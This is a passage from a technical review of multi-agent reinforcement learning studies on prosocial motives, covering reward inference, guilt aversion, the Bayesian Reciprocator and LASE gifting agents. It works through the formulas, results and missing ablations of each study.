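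The swap works well here because batteries are equally valuable to both agents. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot might be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not enjoy. They suggest that physical harm is probably bad for many kinds of agent, but that one agent's tastes and tasks do not apply to others. A cautious version could project only the agent's negative rewards onto others, so that the agent would avoid hurting them without guessing what they like.

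The researchers also wrote the swap by hand, and it required the robot to know what was around the cat even when the cat was out of sight. A penalty of 100 points for harming the cat reduced harm too, so this kind of empathy is most useful for harms that the designer didn't think to penalize.

### Inferring rewards from behavior

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dropped the assumption that both agents want the same things. Their learner watches another agent, which follows a fixed policy, and works backward from its behavior to the rewards that would explain it. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. The learner first fits a value function Q̂ that gives high values to the actions the other agent actually takes. It then calculates

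estimated reward = Q̂(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

and finds the weights on particular events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door, that best reproduce these estimates. Finally, it trains on

β × own reward + (1 − β) × L × other agent's estimated reward,

where L puts the two sets of rewards on a similar scale.

The selfishness β changes with the situation. The learner compares how well each agent can expect to do after an action, and divides the difference by the largest gap any of its available actions could have produced. The result, ρ, is positive if the other agent is ahead. Selfishness is then 1/(1 + e^(−cρ)), where c sets how strongly the learner reacts to ρ, so the social weight w is e^(−cρ). At c = 1, w is 1 when the two agents are level and about 2.7 when the other agent is as far behind as possible. Inequity aversion also favors whoever is behind, but it gives a richer partner's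 reward negative weight, whereas w is always positive here.

In a version of Pacman, the learner could earn 50 points by harming a ghost that chased it. A sympathetic learner harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always avoiding the ghost was easier to learn than sometimes avoiding it and sometimes hunting it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from easier learning, as with inequity aversion.

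Two other games show more clearly where the inferences went wrong. The learner and the other agent each collected pellets of their own color, and only the learner could open a door, at a cost of 1 point. In one layout, all of the other agent's pellets were out of reach until the door opened. In the second, only one of them was. These are the rewards that the learner inferred for the other agent:

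| Event | All pellets out of reach | One pellet out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Other agent eats its pellet | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Learner eats its own pellet | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Door | 10.8 | −2.3 |
| Taking a step | −1.9 | −4.2 |

The door was useful to the other agent only as a way to reach pellets. In the first layout, the learner nonetheless valued it at nine times as much as a pellet. This mistake did no harm, since it led the learner to open the door. In the second layout, the other agent might be far away when the door opened and benefit only later, and the learner inferred that the open door was bad for it. The learner still opened the door because it valued the other agent's pellets, but it did so less often. (The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the door counted only once in the first layout and for as long as it stayed open in the second.)

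The learner also inferred that the other agent disliked seeing it eat its own pellets, even though the other agent had no use for them. When the researchers raised c in the second layout, the learner gave these estimates more weight and finished its own task less often, which helped neither agent.

Errors of this kind are hard to rule out because many sets of rewards can explain the same behavior. Doubling all of an agent's rewards, for instance, would not change what it does, so an observer can't tell from its behavior how much it cares. Senadeera and colleagues chose L so that the sizes of the reward weights added up to the same total for both agents. But if one weight is much too large, this scaling makes all the others too small. In one Pacman maze, the learner inferred that the ghost lost 224 points for an ordinary step but only 150 for harm.

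### Using one's own values as a yardstick

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, tried to fix the scaling problem by bringing back the learner's own value function. A neural network alters the other agent's view of the scene so that the learner, given the altered scene, would choose the same action the other agent chose. For example, if the learner collects red pellets and the other agent collects yellow ones, recoloring the yellow pellets red would make the learner head for them too. The learner then uses its own value for the altered scene as an estimate of how the other agent values the original.

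Training the network minimizes

(1 − δ) × error in predicting the other agent's action + δ × amount of change to the scene,

which favors the smallest change that explains the action. It also lets a person check the inference by looking at the redrawn scene.

Senadeera and colleagues compared EMOTE with the earlier sympathy method in four new games. When one pellet lay behind a door, the earlier method again scored opening the door as slightly bad for the other agent. In a game where the agents could harm each other, it did not score the harm as bad for the other agent. The learner using it rarely won and did about as much harm as a selfish learner. EMOTE's estimates changed less between layouts. Its learners generally behaved more considerately, but in one of the two games with harm they won less often than selfish learners.

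In both of those games, a hand-written rule for redrawing the scene led to less harm than the trained network did. A button determined which agent could harm the other, so the network had to learn to reverse the button's state. In the first game, one version of the network turned a 0 into about 0.76 and a 1 into about 0.24, so it had only partly learned the reversal.

EMOTE also assumes, rather than learns, how strongly the other agent cares. It treats a yellow pellet as worth as much to the other agent as a red one is to the learner. This is a sensible starting point, but the other agent's choices alone can't confirm it, because an agent that slightly prefers yellow pellets might take exactly the same route as one that badly needs them.

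### Self-referenced rewards

Mohamed and colleagues avoided working backward from choices. Their agents look at what happens to others and estimate what the same events would have been worth to themselves. During training, each agent receives every other agent's observations and actions, but not their rewards. It trains a model, f, to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies the model to another agent's experience:

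agent i's estimate of agent j's reward = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

An agent that has eaten apples learns that they are worth 1 point, so when it sees another agent eat one, it infers that the other agent got 1 point. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this doesn't require the other agent to choose well. But the observing agent does need some experience of the event. An agent that spent all its time cleaning could forget what apples are worth, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and keeps training on them.

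In the simplest version of the method, the estimates replace true rewards in a standard prosocial reward. This can be inequity aversion or a benevolent reward, which rises with the average of the other agents' running totals. (The researchers also tested a form of social value orientation.)

Another version leaves the agent's reward alone and changes how strongly training reinforces each action. The agent calculates its own advantage, and also scores how much better each other agent's step went than it would have expected in that agent's position. For a benevolent agent,

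strength of reinforcement = own advantage + α × average score of the others

Advantage Alignment also reinforces actions that go well for a partner, but it discourages them when the agent has been doing badly. By contrast, α is always positive here, so the agent's concern for others doesn't depend on how they have treated it.

The version that changes the reward can also include a look-ahead, in which the agent adds the future reward it would expect in another agent's position to what that agent has already earned. In Cleanup, this should keep the agent from judging a cleaner to be poor when apples are about to grow for that cleaner.

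### Results in three games

Mohamed and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Escape Room and Cleanup, and groups of seven in Harvest. They used three training runs to choose the settings for each method, then trained new agents with those settings on eight random seeds not used in that choice. This makes lucky runs less likely to skew the comparison than reporting the best of many settings would.

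The table gives each group's total return and the return of its poorest agent. The benevolent estimators use their estimates to change the strength of reinforcement, while the inequity-averse estimators use theirs in the reward, with the look-ahead.

| Agents | Escape Room total | Cleanup total | Cleanup poorest | Harvest total | Harvest poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
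| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Escape Room, selfish learners never learned to open the door, while the best estimating agents reached the optimum of 17. These agents could learn from their own exits that reaching the open door is worth 10 points, and then recognize the same benefit when others got out. An agent that had never been through the door could not do this. Benevolent agents that used estimates in their reward without the look-ahead earned nothing. Only three of the 16 estimating variants tested with five agents reached at least 90% of the optimum.

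As with true rewards, the same agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent keep a record of how everyone had done over many episodes, and reduced the gains of agents that had been ahead. The agents then shared the job of pulling the lever, but their groups earned only about three quarters of the optimal reward.

The loss came from poor coordination. In the five-agent groups, each agent pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If they chose independently, the probability that exactly three would pull it is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 0.18. The researchers observed the same rate. Giving everyone a shared record of the true returns changed little. These agents could estimate who had done well, but could not tell who would pull the lever this time. Sharing this role efficiently requires both estimating others'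 welfare and predicting their actions.

In Cleanup, the inequity-averse estimators collected about 12% less than the benevolent agents with true rewards, though this difference is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Their poorest agent got 252 apples, while the poorest benevolent agent got none. Each inequity-averse agent ate about a fifth of the apples, but the two lowest earners did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split.

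The inequity-averse estimators also beat the inequity-averse agents with true rewards, probably more because they considered what others were about to earn than because they had to estimate what others had already earned. The agents with true rewards had no such look-ahead. It doubled the estimators' returns, so without it the estimators would have collected roughly 680 apples, fewer than the 964 that the agents with true rewards collected.

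The results also depended on how the agents used their estimates. Benevolent agents that included the estimates in their reward, without the look-ahead, collected 1,512 apples and left their poorest agent with nothing, much like the agents with true rewards. When the estimates changed the strength of reinforcement instead, the poorest agent got 83, although the two lowest earners still did 89% of the cleaning.

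In Harvest, benevolent agents achieved higher totals with other agents' true rewards than with estimates. Those using estimates still learned some restraint. Their total was twice that of the selfish learners, and they ate their apples about four times later on average. When an agent stripped a patch, it saw that other agents' prospects had worsened, and training made it less likely to repeat the action. Estimating rewards was harder in this game, partly because the 50-point fine dominated what the model learned.

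The group's total was higher with true rewards, at 657 points, but one agent received about 560 of them. The fairer results in Harvest aren't good evidence of concern for others, because a control agent that only rescaled its own reward, with no information about anyone else, left the poorest agent with 31 points, the most under any method in this game. The group's total with that control was 302.

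The policy-update version also weakened in larger groups because it averages over all the other agents, which gives each one less weight. In Escape Room, benevolent agents using it earned 93% of the optimum with five agents, 69% with ten and nothing with twelve. Inequity-averse agents whose rewards included the estimates stayed at the optimum in groups of three to twelve.

### Good motives with bad estimates

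In the main experiments, each agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues then limited the view to a 15-by-15 window around each agent and retuned every method. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse estimators, which had shared the apples well with the full view, earned nothing with the limited one. Their reward estimates were still accurate, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards.

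The researchers found the cause by changing one part at a time. When they removed only the look-ahead, the agents collected 111 apples on average. Agents that learned from true rewards could collect 573 without the look-ahead, but they also earned nothing when the researchers added it. So the look-ahead prevented cooperation even when the agents knew exactly what everyone had earned.

An agent using the look-ahead has to estimate another agent's prospects from that agent's small window, which may show a part of the map the first agent has never seen from that position. Suppose two agents are level, each with a running total of 3 and prospects worth 2. If one of them estimates the other's prospects as 0, it calculates that it is 2 ahead and receives a penalty for a lead that doesn't exist. Eating an apple would make the apparent lead bigger. If every agent makes this mistake, the aversion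 to being ahead can stop them all from eating, and the group collects nothing.

The benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update were much more robust, collecting about 1,280 apples with the small window, nearly the same number as before. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a misjudgment adds noise to how these agents learn, whereas when the estimates are part of the reward, it becomes something the agent works to avoid. Giving the agents a memory raised the benevolent group's total to 1,725 apples and let the inequity-averse group recover to about 400.

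This failure suggests that the objective alone doesn't determine whether modeling helps or harms others. The agents had the same motive and tuning method with both views, but the look-ahead helped when they could judge one another's prospects and hurt when they couldn't.

Agents can also misjudge others by assuming that everyone values things equally. In a further test, two of the five Cleanup agents got 2 points per apple instead of 1. The three ordinary agents therefore valued these two agents' apples at half their true worth (k = 1/2), and the two valued the ordinary agents' apples at twice their true worth (k = 2). The poorest agent still got more points when agents estimated each other's rewards than when they used the true rewards. It got 101 points instead of 1 with benevolent motives, and 224 instead of 117 with inequity aversion.

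This is weaker evidence than it appears that misjudging others is harmless. Under every method, the agents with the higher value ate about as many apples as everyone else, so they ended up with about twice the return. Even agents that received the true rewards, and so could detect the difference, didn't respond to it. A better test would give agents a preference strong enough to change their behavior when they can see the difference, such as a large penalty for being ahead, and then measure how they behave when they can only guess.

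Seeing the gap in rewards can be a disadvantage. In the unequal Harvest game that Demir and colleagues studied, inequity-averse agents with true rewards reacted so badly to the gap that the low earners stopped moving. Agents that valued every apple equally might have avoided this problem, but nobody has tested them in that game.

### The missing selfish agents

Mohamed and colleagues did not include selfish agents with the same reward model, so their study doesn't separate the effect of the prosocial motive from that of the model. Adding them would take some care, because a selfish agent with an unused model would behave just like an ordinary selfish learner. The model's estimates affected behavior only through the agent's concern for others, and training the model did not change the network that chose actions.

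A useful control would let selfish agents use the estimates when choosing actions. They might learn, for example, to go where others were doing well. The existing results show that estimates can replace true rewards in a prosocial agent, but not that they would be useless to a selfish one. The robot-and-cat, sympathetic Pacman and EMOTE experiments have the same gap, because their selfish agents also did not use a model of the other agent's welfare.

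### Concern on only one side

Albarracin and colleagues included selfish agents with a learned model of their partner, and these agents did not cooperate. The design varies an agent's beliefs about its partner separately from its concern for that partner. The agent estimates its partner's general tendency to cooperate, tendency to reciprocate, consistency in choosing, and concern for others. The agent's own concern depends only on the empathy parameter λ, the weight it gives to the partner's expected payoff.

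The agents know the payoff table, so they only have to predict what the partner will do, not how much each outcome is worth to it. This removes the risk of misjudging the partner's welfare, a major problem in the other designs. It also makes the experiment a cleaner test of motive but a less realistic model of empathy.

Albarracin and colleagues also consider separate weights for the agent's own payoff and its partner's. If both weights are positive, only their ratio affects what the agent values, and their size affects how consistently it picks the better option. A negative weight on the partner's payoff represents spite, which λ can't capture because it stays between 0 and 1. A spiteful agent could use the same predictions as an empathic one.

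When both agents had high and similar values of λ, they sustained cooperation. When one cared much more than the other, the less empathic agent systematically exploited the more empathic one. Learning about the partner doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.3 meets a selfish partner that always defects. With the study's payoffs, an agent that plans one round ahead should cooperate when λ is above (p + 1)/5, where p is the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating. If p starts at 0.6, the threshold is 0.32 and the agent defects. As it learns that its partner never cooperates, the threshold falls toward 0.2 and the agent starts cooperating. It then gets 0 points per round while its partner gets 5.

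The better prediction makes this agent easier to exploit. It may infer that its partner has no concern for it, but it uses this only to predict what the partner will do, and it still cares about the partner just as much.

Planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, but slightly reduced it when agents modeled their partner as unlikely to reciprocate. An empathic agent can still decide to sacrifice some of its own reward to help a committed defector, because λ, its concern for its partner, never changes. Preventing this would require that concern to depend on the partner's behavior, as in designs where agents give more to friendlier partners.

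## Guilt and conditional concern: motives that depend on beliefs about the partner

In some designs, how much an agent cares about its partner depends on its beliefs about that partner. A guilt-averse agent loses reward when it thinks it has let its partner down. An agent with conditional concern values its partner's payoff only to the extent that it thinks the partner would do the same.

When an agent's motives depend on its beliefs about its partner, a new belief changes what it wants as well as what it expects, so the agent doesn't divide neatly into a predictor and an objective. The four-way comparison is also harder to run, because a researcher can freeze a guilt-averse agent's belief about what its partner expected, or replace it with a guess, but can't remove it.

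### How guilt aversion works

In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) built a guilt-averse agent and tested it in several Stag Hunts. In one, two players get 40 each if both hunt stag and 20 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

The agent keeps two beliefs. One is p, the probability that its partner will hunt stag. The other is q, the probability that its partner assigns to the agent hunting stag, as far as the agent can tell. After each round, both players learn what the other hunted, and the agent goes through four steps:

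1. It predicts its partner's choice by assuming that the partner is selfish and believes q. With these payoffs, a selfish partner would hunt stag if q is above 2/3.
2. It adjusts its confidence c in such predictions. The new c is (1 − s)c + s if the prediction was right and (1 − s)c if it was wrong, where s sets the speed of learning.
3. It moves p toward its prediction. The new p is (1 − c)p + c if it predicted stag and (1 − c)p if it predicted hare.
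4. It moves q toward what it did itself. The new q is (1 − c)q + c if it hunted stag and (1 − c)q if it hunted hare.

The agent then calculates E, the payoff it thinks its partner expected, and subtracts a penalty if the partner got less:

E = 40pq + 30(1 − p)q + 20(1 − p)(1 − q)

reward = own payoff − θ × max(0, E − partner's payoff)

The guilt sensitivity θ sets how much each point of disappointment costs the agent.

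Suppose the partner hunts hare and E is 25. If the agent also hunts hare, both get 20, which leaves the partner 5 points short of what it expected, so the agent's reward is 20 − 5θ. If the agent hunts stag, it gets nothing, but its partner gets 30 and there is no penalty. Hunting stag is therefore better when θ is above 4. In general, the condition is

θ > 20/(min(E, 30) − 20).

When E is 30 or more, θ only has to be above 2. When E is 20 or less, no sensitivity is high enough, because a partner that gets 20 isn't disappointed. If both players meet the condition, the only pure equilibrium (a pair of definite choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone) is hunting stag together. Without guilt, hunting hare together is also an equilibrium.

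An agent with a fixed social weight w will hunt stag alongside a hare hunter only if w is above 2, because it loses 20 points by doing so and its partner gains 10. Guilt has the same effect as a fixed weight of θ when the partner expects at least 30 points, and a weaker effect when the partner expects less. In either case the agent gives up more than its partner gains, so the pair benefits only if the partner later switches to stag.

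Guilt can also fade, because an agent that repeatedly lets its partner down comes to believe that its partner expects this. Suppose an agent is sure its partner will hunt hare (p = 0) and thinks its partner sees a 50% chance that it will hunt stag (q = 0.5), so that E is 25. If c is 0.5 and the agent hunts hare, q falls to 0.25 and E falls to 22.5. The guilt sensitivity (θ) it needs to hunt stag in the next round rises from 4 to 8. Nguyen and colleagues set θ to 200 in this game, which makes the agent hunt stag whenever E is above 20.1. Even then, six hare hunts in a row would bring E below that threshold, and guilt would no longer make the agent switch to stag.

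### Testing guilt and beliefs separately

With θ at 200, Nguyen and colleagues compared their full agent to a guilt-averse agent that never updated q. They started pairs of each kind with different probabilities of hunting stag and looked at their behavior after 500 steps. The full agents cooperated more, and the difference was largest when both players started out unlikely to hunt stag. This fits the formula, because guilt can change an agent's choice only if the agent thinks its partner expects a higher payoff than it would get if both hunted hare.

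The only test that removed guilt but kept theory of mind was a group tournament, in which agents met at random and played a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 for 5,000 rounds. In larger groups, agents with theory of mind but no guilt learned to cooperate much more slowly than full agents, which had both, and earned less over the last 100 rounds. In small groups, adding one full agent raised the reward of a group of simpler learners, whose rule made them more likely to hunt stag after a round in which both players made the same choice and less likely otherwise. Cooperation is also easier in this Stag Hunt than in the one with payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0. A selfish player should hunt stag here if the chance that its partner does so is above 1/2, compared with 2/3 in the other game.

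A third test used a four-by-four grid with a moving stag and stationary hares. Here Nguyen and colleagues compared four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Starting near the stag | Starting near the hares |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Did not learn to cooperate | Did not learn to cooperate |
| Inequity-averse | Cooperated | Cooperated, but learned slowest |
| Guilt-averse, q never updated | Cooperated | Cooperated, learned faster |
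| Guilt-averse, q updated | Cooperated | Cooperated, learned fastest |

When they started near the stag, the three kinds of agents with social motives did about equally well, so theory of mind added little. It helped when hares were the easy option.

In a Stag Hunt, inequity aversion penalizes an agent for hunting hare while its partner hunts stag. But two hare hunters earn the same amount, so neither is penalized and neither has a new reason to switch to stag. Guilt gives each of them a reason to switch if it thinks the other hoped for more.

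These comparisons suggest that guilt works better with up-to-date beliefs, and that in large groups theory of mind works better with guilt. No single game has a full four-way comparison, because the grid test has no agent with theory of mind but without guilt. Nguyen and colleagues present most of the results as plots, so it is hard to state how large the differences are. Their agents find out after every round whether the partner's behavior counted as cooperative, which an agent in a game like Cleanup would have to work out for itself.

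In a Stag Hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium for selfish players, so guilt only has to move a pair from one equilibrium to another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt has the harder task of making cooperation an equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two guilt-averse agents that expect cooperation from each other will keep cooperating if θ is above 2/3, since defecting would earn 2 more points but leave the partner 3 short. Now suppose one of these agents meets a selfish partner that always defects and has come to expect 5 points per round. Defecting would earn the agent 1 point instead of 0 but leave the partner 4 short, so the agent prefers to cooperate if θ is above 1/4. Cooperating also keeps q high, which maintains the expectation that the agent feels bound to meet. An agent with enough guilt to keep cooperating with another guilt-averse agent can therefore also be exploited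 by a selfish one, much like an agent with a fixed concern for others.

Network structure can protect guilt-prone agents from exploiters. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) simulated the evolution of guilt among agents that interact only with their neighbors in a network. It distinguishes two forms of guilt. Social guilt lowers an agent's payoff because understanding others' internal states takes effort. Non-social guilt needs no model of others, because it depends only on an agent's awareness of its own states. Guilt-prone strategies dominated over a wider range of payoff losses in networks than in populations where any two agents could interact, and cooperation was higher. Agents with either form of guilt could survive by clustering with other guilt-prone agents, which shielded them from exploiters. This shielding mattered most for non-social guilt.

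### The Bayesian Reciprocator

An agent can also protect itself by withdrawing its concern from selfish partners. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, whose objective is

own payoff + Σ (probability that partner j has this same objective) × partner j's payoff.

The social weight w for each partner is therefore a belief, and it lies between 0 and 1. The definition refers to itself, but the agent only has to decide which of a short list of types its partner belongs to. In the basic version, a partner is either selfish (w = 0), altruistic (w = 1 toward everyone) or another Bayesian Reciprocator. The agent learns in a loop:

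1. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that a new partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and splits the rest evenly among the other types.
2. When the partner acts, the agent works out what each type would have chosen, given the payoffs and what that type would believe about the other player.
3. It multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that this type would produce the observed action, allowing for occasional errors, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
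4. It uses the updated probability as its w when it next acts.

Suppose Alice can either keep 1 point or give it up so that Bob gets 3, and Bob then has the same choice toward her. Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and players make errors 2.5% of the time, as in the main simulations. Giving is worthwhile for Bob when w is above 1/3. If Alice gives, his estimate of the probability that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator rises from 0.5 to about 0.66, and he gives in return. If she keeps her point, his estimate falls to about 0.02 and he keeps his too, because normally only a selfish player would keep in her position.

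The calculation is harder if Bob moved first and kept. Alice might then keep because she is selfish or because she thinks Bob is, so Bob has to consider what she believes about him. That could lead to an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by giving each pair one shared set of beliefs, the ones an outsider would form after seeing everything both players saw.

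The same reasoning can lead Bob to stop giving to Alice because she was generous. Suppose Bob keeps by mistake and Alice gives anyway. A Bayesian Reciprocator would have kept, so Bob concludes that Alice is altruistic. His probability that she shares his objective falls to about 0.02, the same as if she had been selfish, and he has no reason to give her anything from then on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it recognizes as its own type. Modeling an altruist more accurately leads this agent to exploit her, even though its objective gives positive weight to other people's payoffs. In the simulations, Bayesian Reciprocators were slow to tell altruists from their own type because both cooperate at first. They were faster when they could watch altruists giving to players already known to be selfish.

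### Results in evolutionary tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in evolving populations. In each generation, one player usually copies another, with higher earners more likely to be copied, but occasionally switches to a random type instead. The types that earn the most points therefore spread, regardless of how well agents do by their own objectives.

The main test used games that never repeated exactly. In each game, a program picked a player to decide and generated a random set of options for giving up some of their own payoff to benefit others, along with the option of doing nothing. A fixed rule such as tit-for-tat didn't apply, because no action was labeled "cooperate". Ten players competed, each selfish, altruistic or a Bayesian Reciprocator.

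| Setting | When Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type |
|---|---|
| Private interactions, 2.5% errors | Pairs met at least three times |
| Private interactions, nine per pair | Error rate below 30% |
| Pairs meet once, everyone watches, players sometimes act by mistake | Still most common at error rates above 20% |
| Pairs meet once, everyone watches, players sometimes misperceive | Misperception rate below 7.5% |

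Misperception is more harmful because players who saw different things form different beliefs but assume they agree. In the settings where Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type, the population also earned more, so the Reciprocators were succeeding by cooperating.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in populations of 100, against tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, an extortion strategy and several other fixed rules. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperation broke down once the error rate passed 10%, and players that always defect took over. With it, the Bayesian Reciprocator still won at error rates two to three times as high. It was the most common type in nearly every setting, whether players moved at the same time or took turns. The best fixed rule differed between those two versions of the game.

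A Bayesian Reciprocator tolerates errors because it judges each move in light of its partner's earlier ones. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the latest move, so a single mistake can start a long exchange of retaliation between two such players. A Bayesian Reciprocator that has seen its partner give ten times will treat one refusal as a mistake. It is less forgiving early on, when it has little other evidence.

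### Which part of the Bayesian Reciprocator does the work

The selfish and altruistic players in these tournaments are not clean ablations of the Bayesian Reciprocator. The altruist cares about everyone and doesn't use inference to decide whom to help, so it differs from the Reciprocator in both how much it cares and what its concern depends on. A closer control would fix w at its starting value of 0.5. That agent would give to any partner whenever the benefit was more than twice the cost, and selfish players could exploit it.

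The main experiments also lack a selfish agent that makes the same inferences. In the varied games, only one player decides at a time, so a selfish agent that considered only its immediate payoff would refuse every costly gift, whatever it believed about the others. Inference could help it only if it planned ahead and recognized that Bayesian Reciprocators reward players who seem to share their objective.

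Such an agent might be a serious rival, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the behavior of a Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting it. Suppose two players meet nine times, and each time both can give up 1 point to give the other 3. Two Bayesian Reciprocators would get about 18 points each. A selfish mimic that gave in every meeting but the last would get 19 and leave its partner with 15. The mimic would have to know which meeting was the last, and if mimics spread, they would gain by defecting earlier and earlier. Still, the simulations only included selfish players that defect from the start, which are the easiest to detect.

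In *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, Qi and Vul (2020) came closer to separating the two factors. They gave agents a fixed social weight of 0, 1 or −1, making them selfish, altruistic or spiteful, and built each kind with and without theory of mind. An agent without it assumed that its opponent was equally likely to choose either action. An agent with it treated its opponent as one of these simpler agents and estimated the opponent's social weight from its choices. The six agents and a tit-for-tat player played in pairs for 100 rounds, with payoffs that changed every round.

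The value of theory of mind depended on how much the games varied:

- When every round was some version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents earned about the same with and without theory of mind. In a simulated evolution, tit-for-tat took over, and altruists with and without theory of mind died out quickly.
- When the rounds included every kind of symmetric two-player game, the population ended up at about 70% selfish agents without theory of mind and 30% selfish agents with it.
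- When the games could also be asymmetric, selfish agents with theory of mind took over.

In the symmetric games, theory of mind helped selfish agents against the simpler agents that their model assumed. It hurt them against tit-for-tat, and hurt them more against selfish and altruistic opponents that also had theory of mind. This was mainly because they treated these opponents as simpler agents and so made wrong predictions.

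Altruists with theory of mind disappeared even though they had both prosocial motives and a model of their opponents, which together are supposed to produce cooperation. Like the agents of Albarracin and colleagues, they used what they learned about an opponent only to predict its next move. The Bayesian Reciprocator makes a similar inference but uses it to set its own concern for the opponent. The difference in outcome suggests that theory of mind helps prosocial agents survive by directing their concern toward the right partners, although the two studies used different games and opponents.

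Qi and Vul measured what agents earned and which ones survived, not how often they cooperated or what happened to their partners. Their study therefore shows that theory of mind can benefit a selfish agent, but not whether the benefit comes from cooperation or exploitation. In a follow-up, *The Evolution of Theory of Mind on Welfare Tradeoff Ratios* (2022), they found that none of the environments usually studied in game theory favor the ability to infer how much another person cares about oneself. That seems to conflict with the Bayesian Reciprocator's success in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, that agent also has a motive that depends on this ability, and its advantage may come from having both.

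Theory of mind can also evolve in a shallow form. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) models the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game with the larger share of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. A perfect reasoner works backward from the last turn, sees that each player would gain by stopping one turn before the other, and stops at once. In the simulations, strategies that reasoned only a limited number of steps did well, provided that players sometimes made reasoning mistakes and could gain more by waiting. A tendency toward optimism evolved along with these mistakes. Players don't have to care about each other in this game, and modeling a partner less thoroughly can leave both better off.

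### Gifts in return for help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built an agent called LASE that gives away part of its reward after a partner does something useful. Whatever the agent gives, it loses, so gifts don't change the group's total. The share of its reward that it gives to a partner is

[Q(actual actions) − Σ p(b′) × Q(partner does b′ instead)] / [(N − 1) × (highest Q − lowest Q)].

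Q is the agent's own expected future reward, b′ ranges over the partner's possible actions, and p(b′) is the probability the agent assigned to each one. N is the number of agents, and the highest and lowest Q correspond to the partner's best and worst possible actions. The formula compares how well the agent is doing with how well it expected to do, given its prediction of the partner. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

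The agent uses its own view of the map to estimate what the partner sees, then predicts that the partner will do what the agent itself would do with that view. Each agent learns to maximize what it has after giving and receiving gifts.

When the formula is applied to the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that expected its partner to cooperate with probability p gives the partner a share 1 − p of its reward if the partner cooperates and nothing if the partner defects. A partner expected to cooperate 30% of the time gets 70% of the agent's reward for cooperating, and one expected to cooperate 90% of the time gets 10%. Kong and colleagues compare this to the happiness people feel when someone they thought unkind helps them. But under the same rule, a partner that the agent was certain would cooperate gets nothing.

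This limits how much cooperation the gifts can sustain. Kong and colleagues used payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and 1.2 and −0.2 when only one player defects. If both agents predict each other accurately, their learning equations balance when each cooperates with probability 5/6. Above that rate, the gifts are too small to outweigh the gain from defecting, though the agents they trained cooperated about 93% of the time. If both agents instead always assumed a 50% chance that their partner would cooperate, each would give away half its reward whenever the partner did. Each would then do better by cooperating, whatever the other did, so less accurate predictions could support more cooperation in this game.

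### What the predictions add to LASE

Kong and colleagues ran nearly this comparison in larger games by replacing the agent's prediction of its partner with equal odds for every action. Total rewards fell somewhat, but not significantly. The change had a larger effect on the size of the gifts and, in some games, on how equal the agents' rewards were. The table gives the average gifting weight and an equality score, where 1 means equal rewards.

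| Game | Gifts, with prediction | Gifts, equal odds | Equality, with prediction | Equality, equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 0.222 | 0.343 | 0.835 | 0.848 |
| Cleanup | 0.346 | 0.457 | 0.802 | 0.685 |
| Snowdrift | 0.234 | 0.354 | 0.951 | 0.862 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.072 | 0.081 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

In the Snowdrift game, any of four agents can clear a pile of snow, which takes 4 points from that agent and gives all four agents 6 points each. Most of the cooperation seems to come from giving partners rewards for useful actions. To do this, an agent must know how those actions affect its own prospects, but it doesn't need to predict them. The comparison still needs a version that predicts partners' actions but gives no rewards, because the selfish learners in the study did neither.

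With gifts and predictions together, groups of LASE agents earned 56.5 points in a larger, eight-agent version of Cleanup, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents, 3.5 for agents with an influence reward and 0.1 for selfish learners. In the larger Snowdrift game, LASE only narrowly beat inequity aversion, by 232.6 to 227.8. Agents that learned from the group's total reward did better than LASE in the four-player Cleanup, Snowdrift and Coin Game, but they need access to everyone's rewards.

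### LASE with selfish partners

Kong and colleagues also placed one LASE agent in Cleanup with three partners that followed fixed rules. It gave the most to the partner that always cleaned, less to one that acted at random, and least to one that only went after apples.

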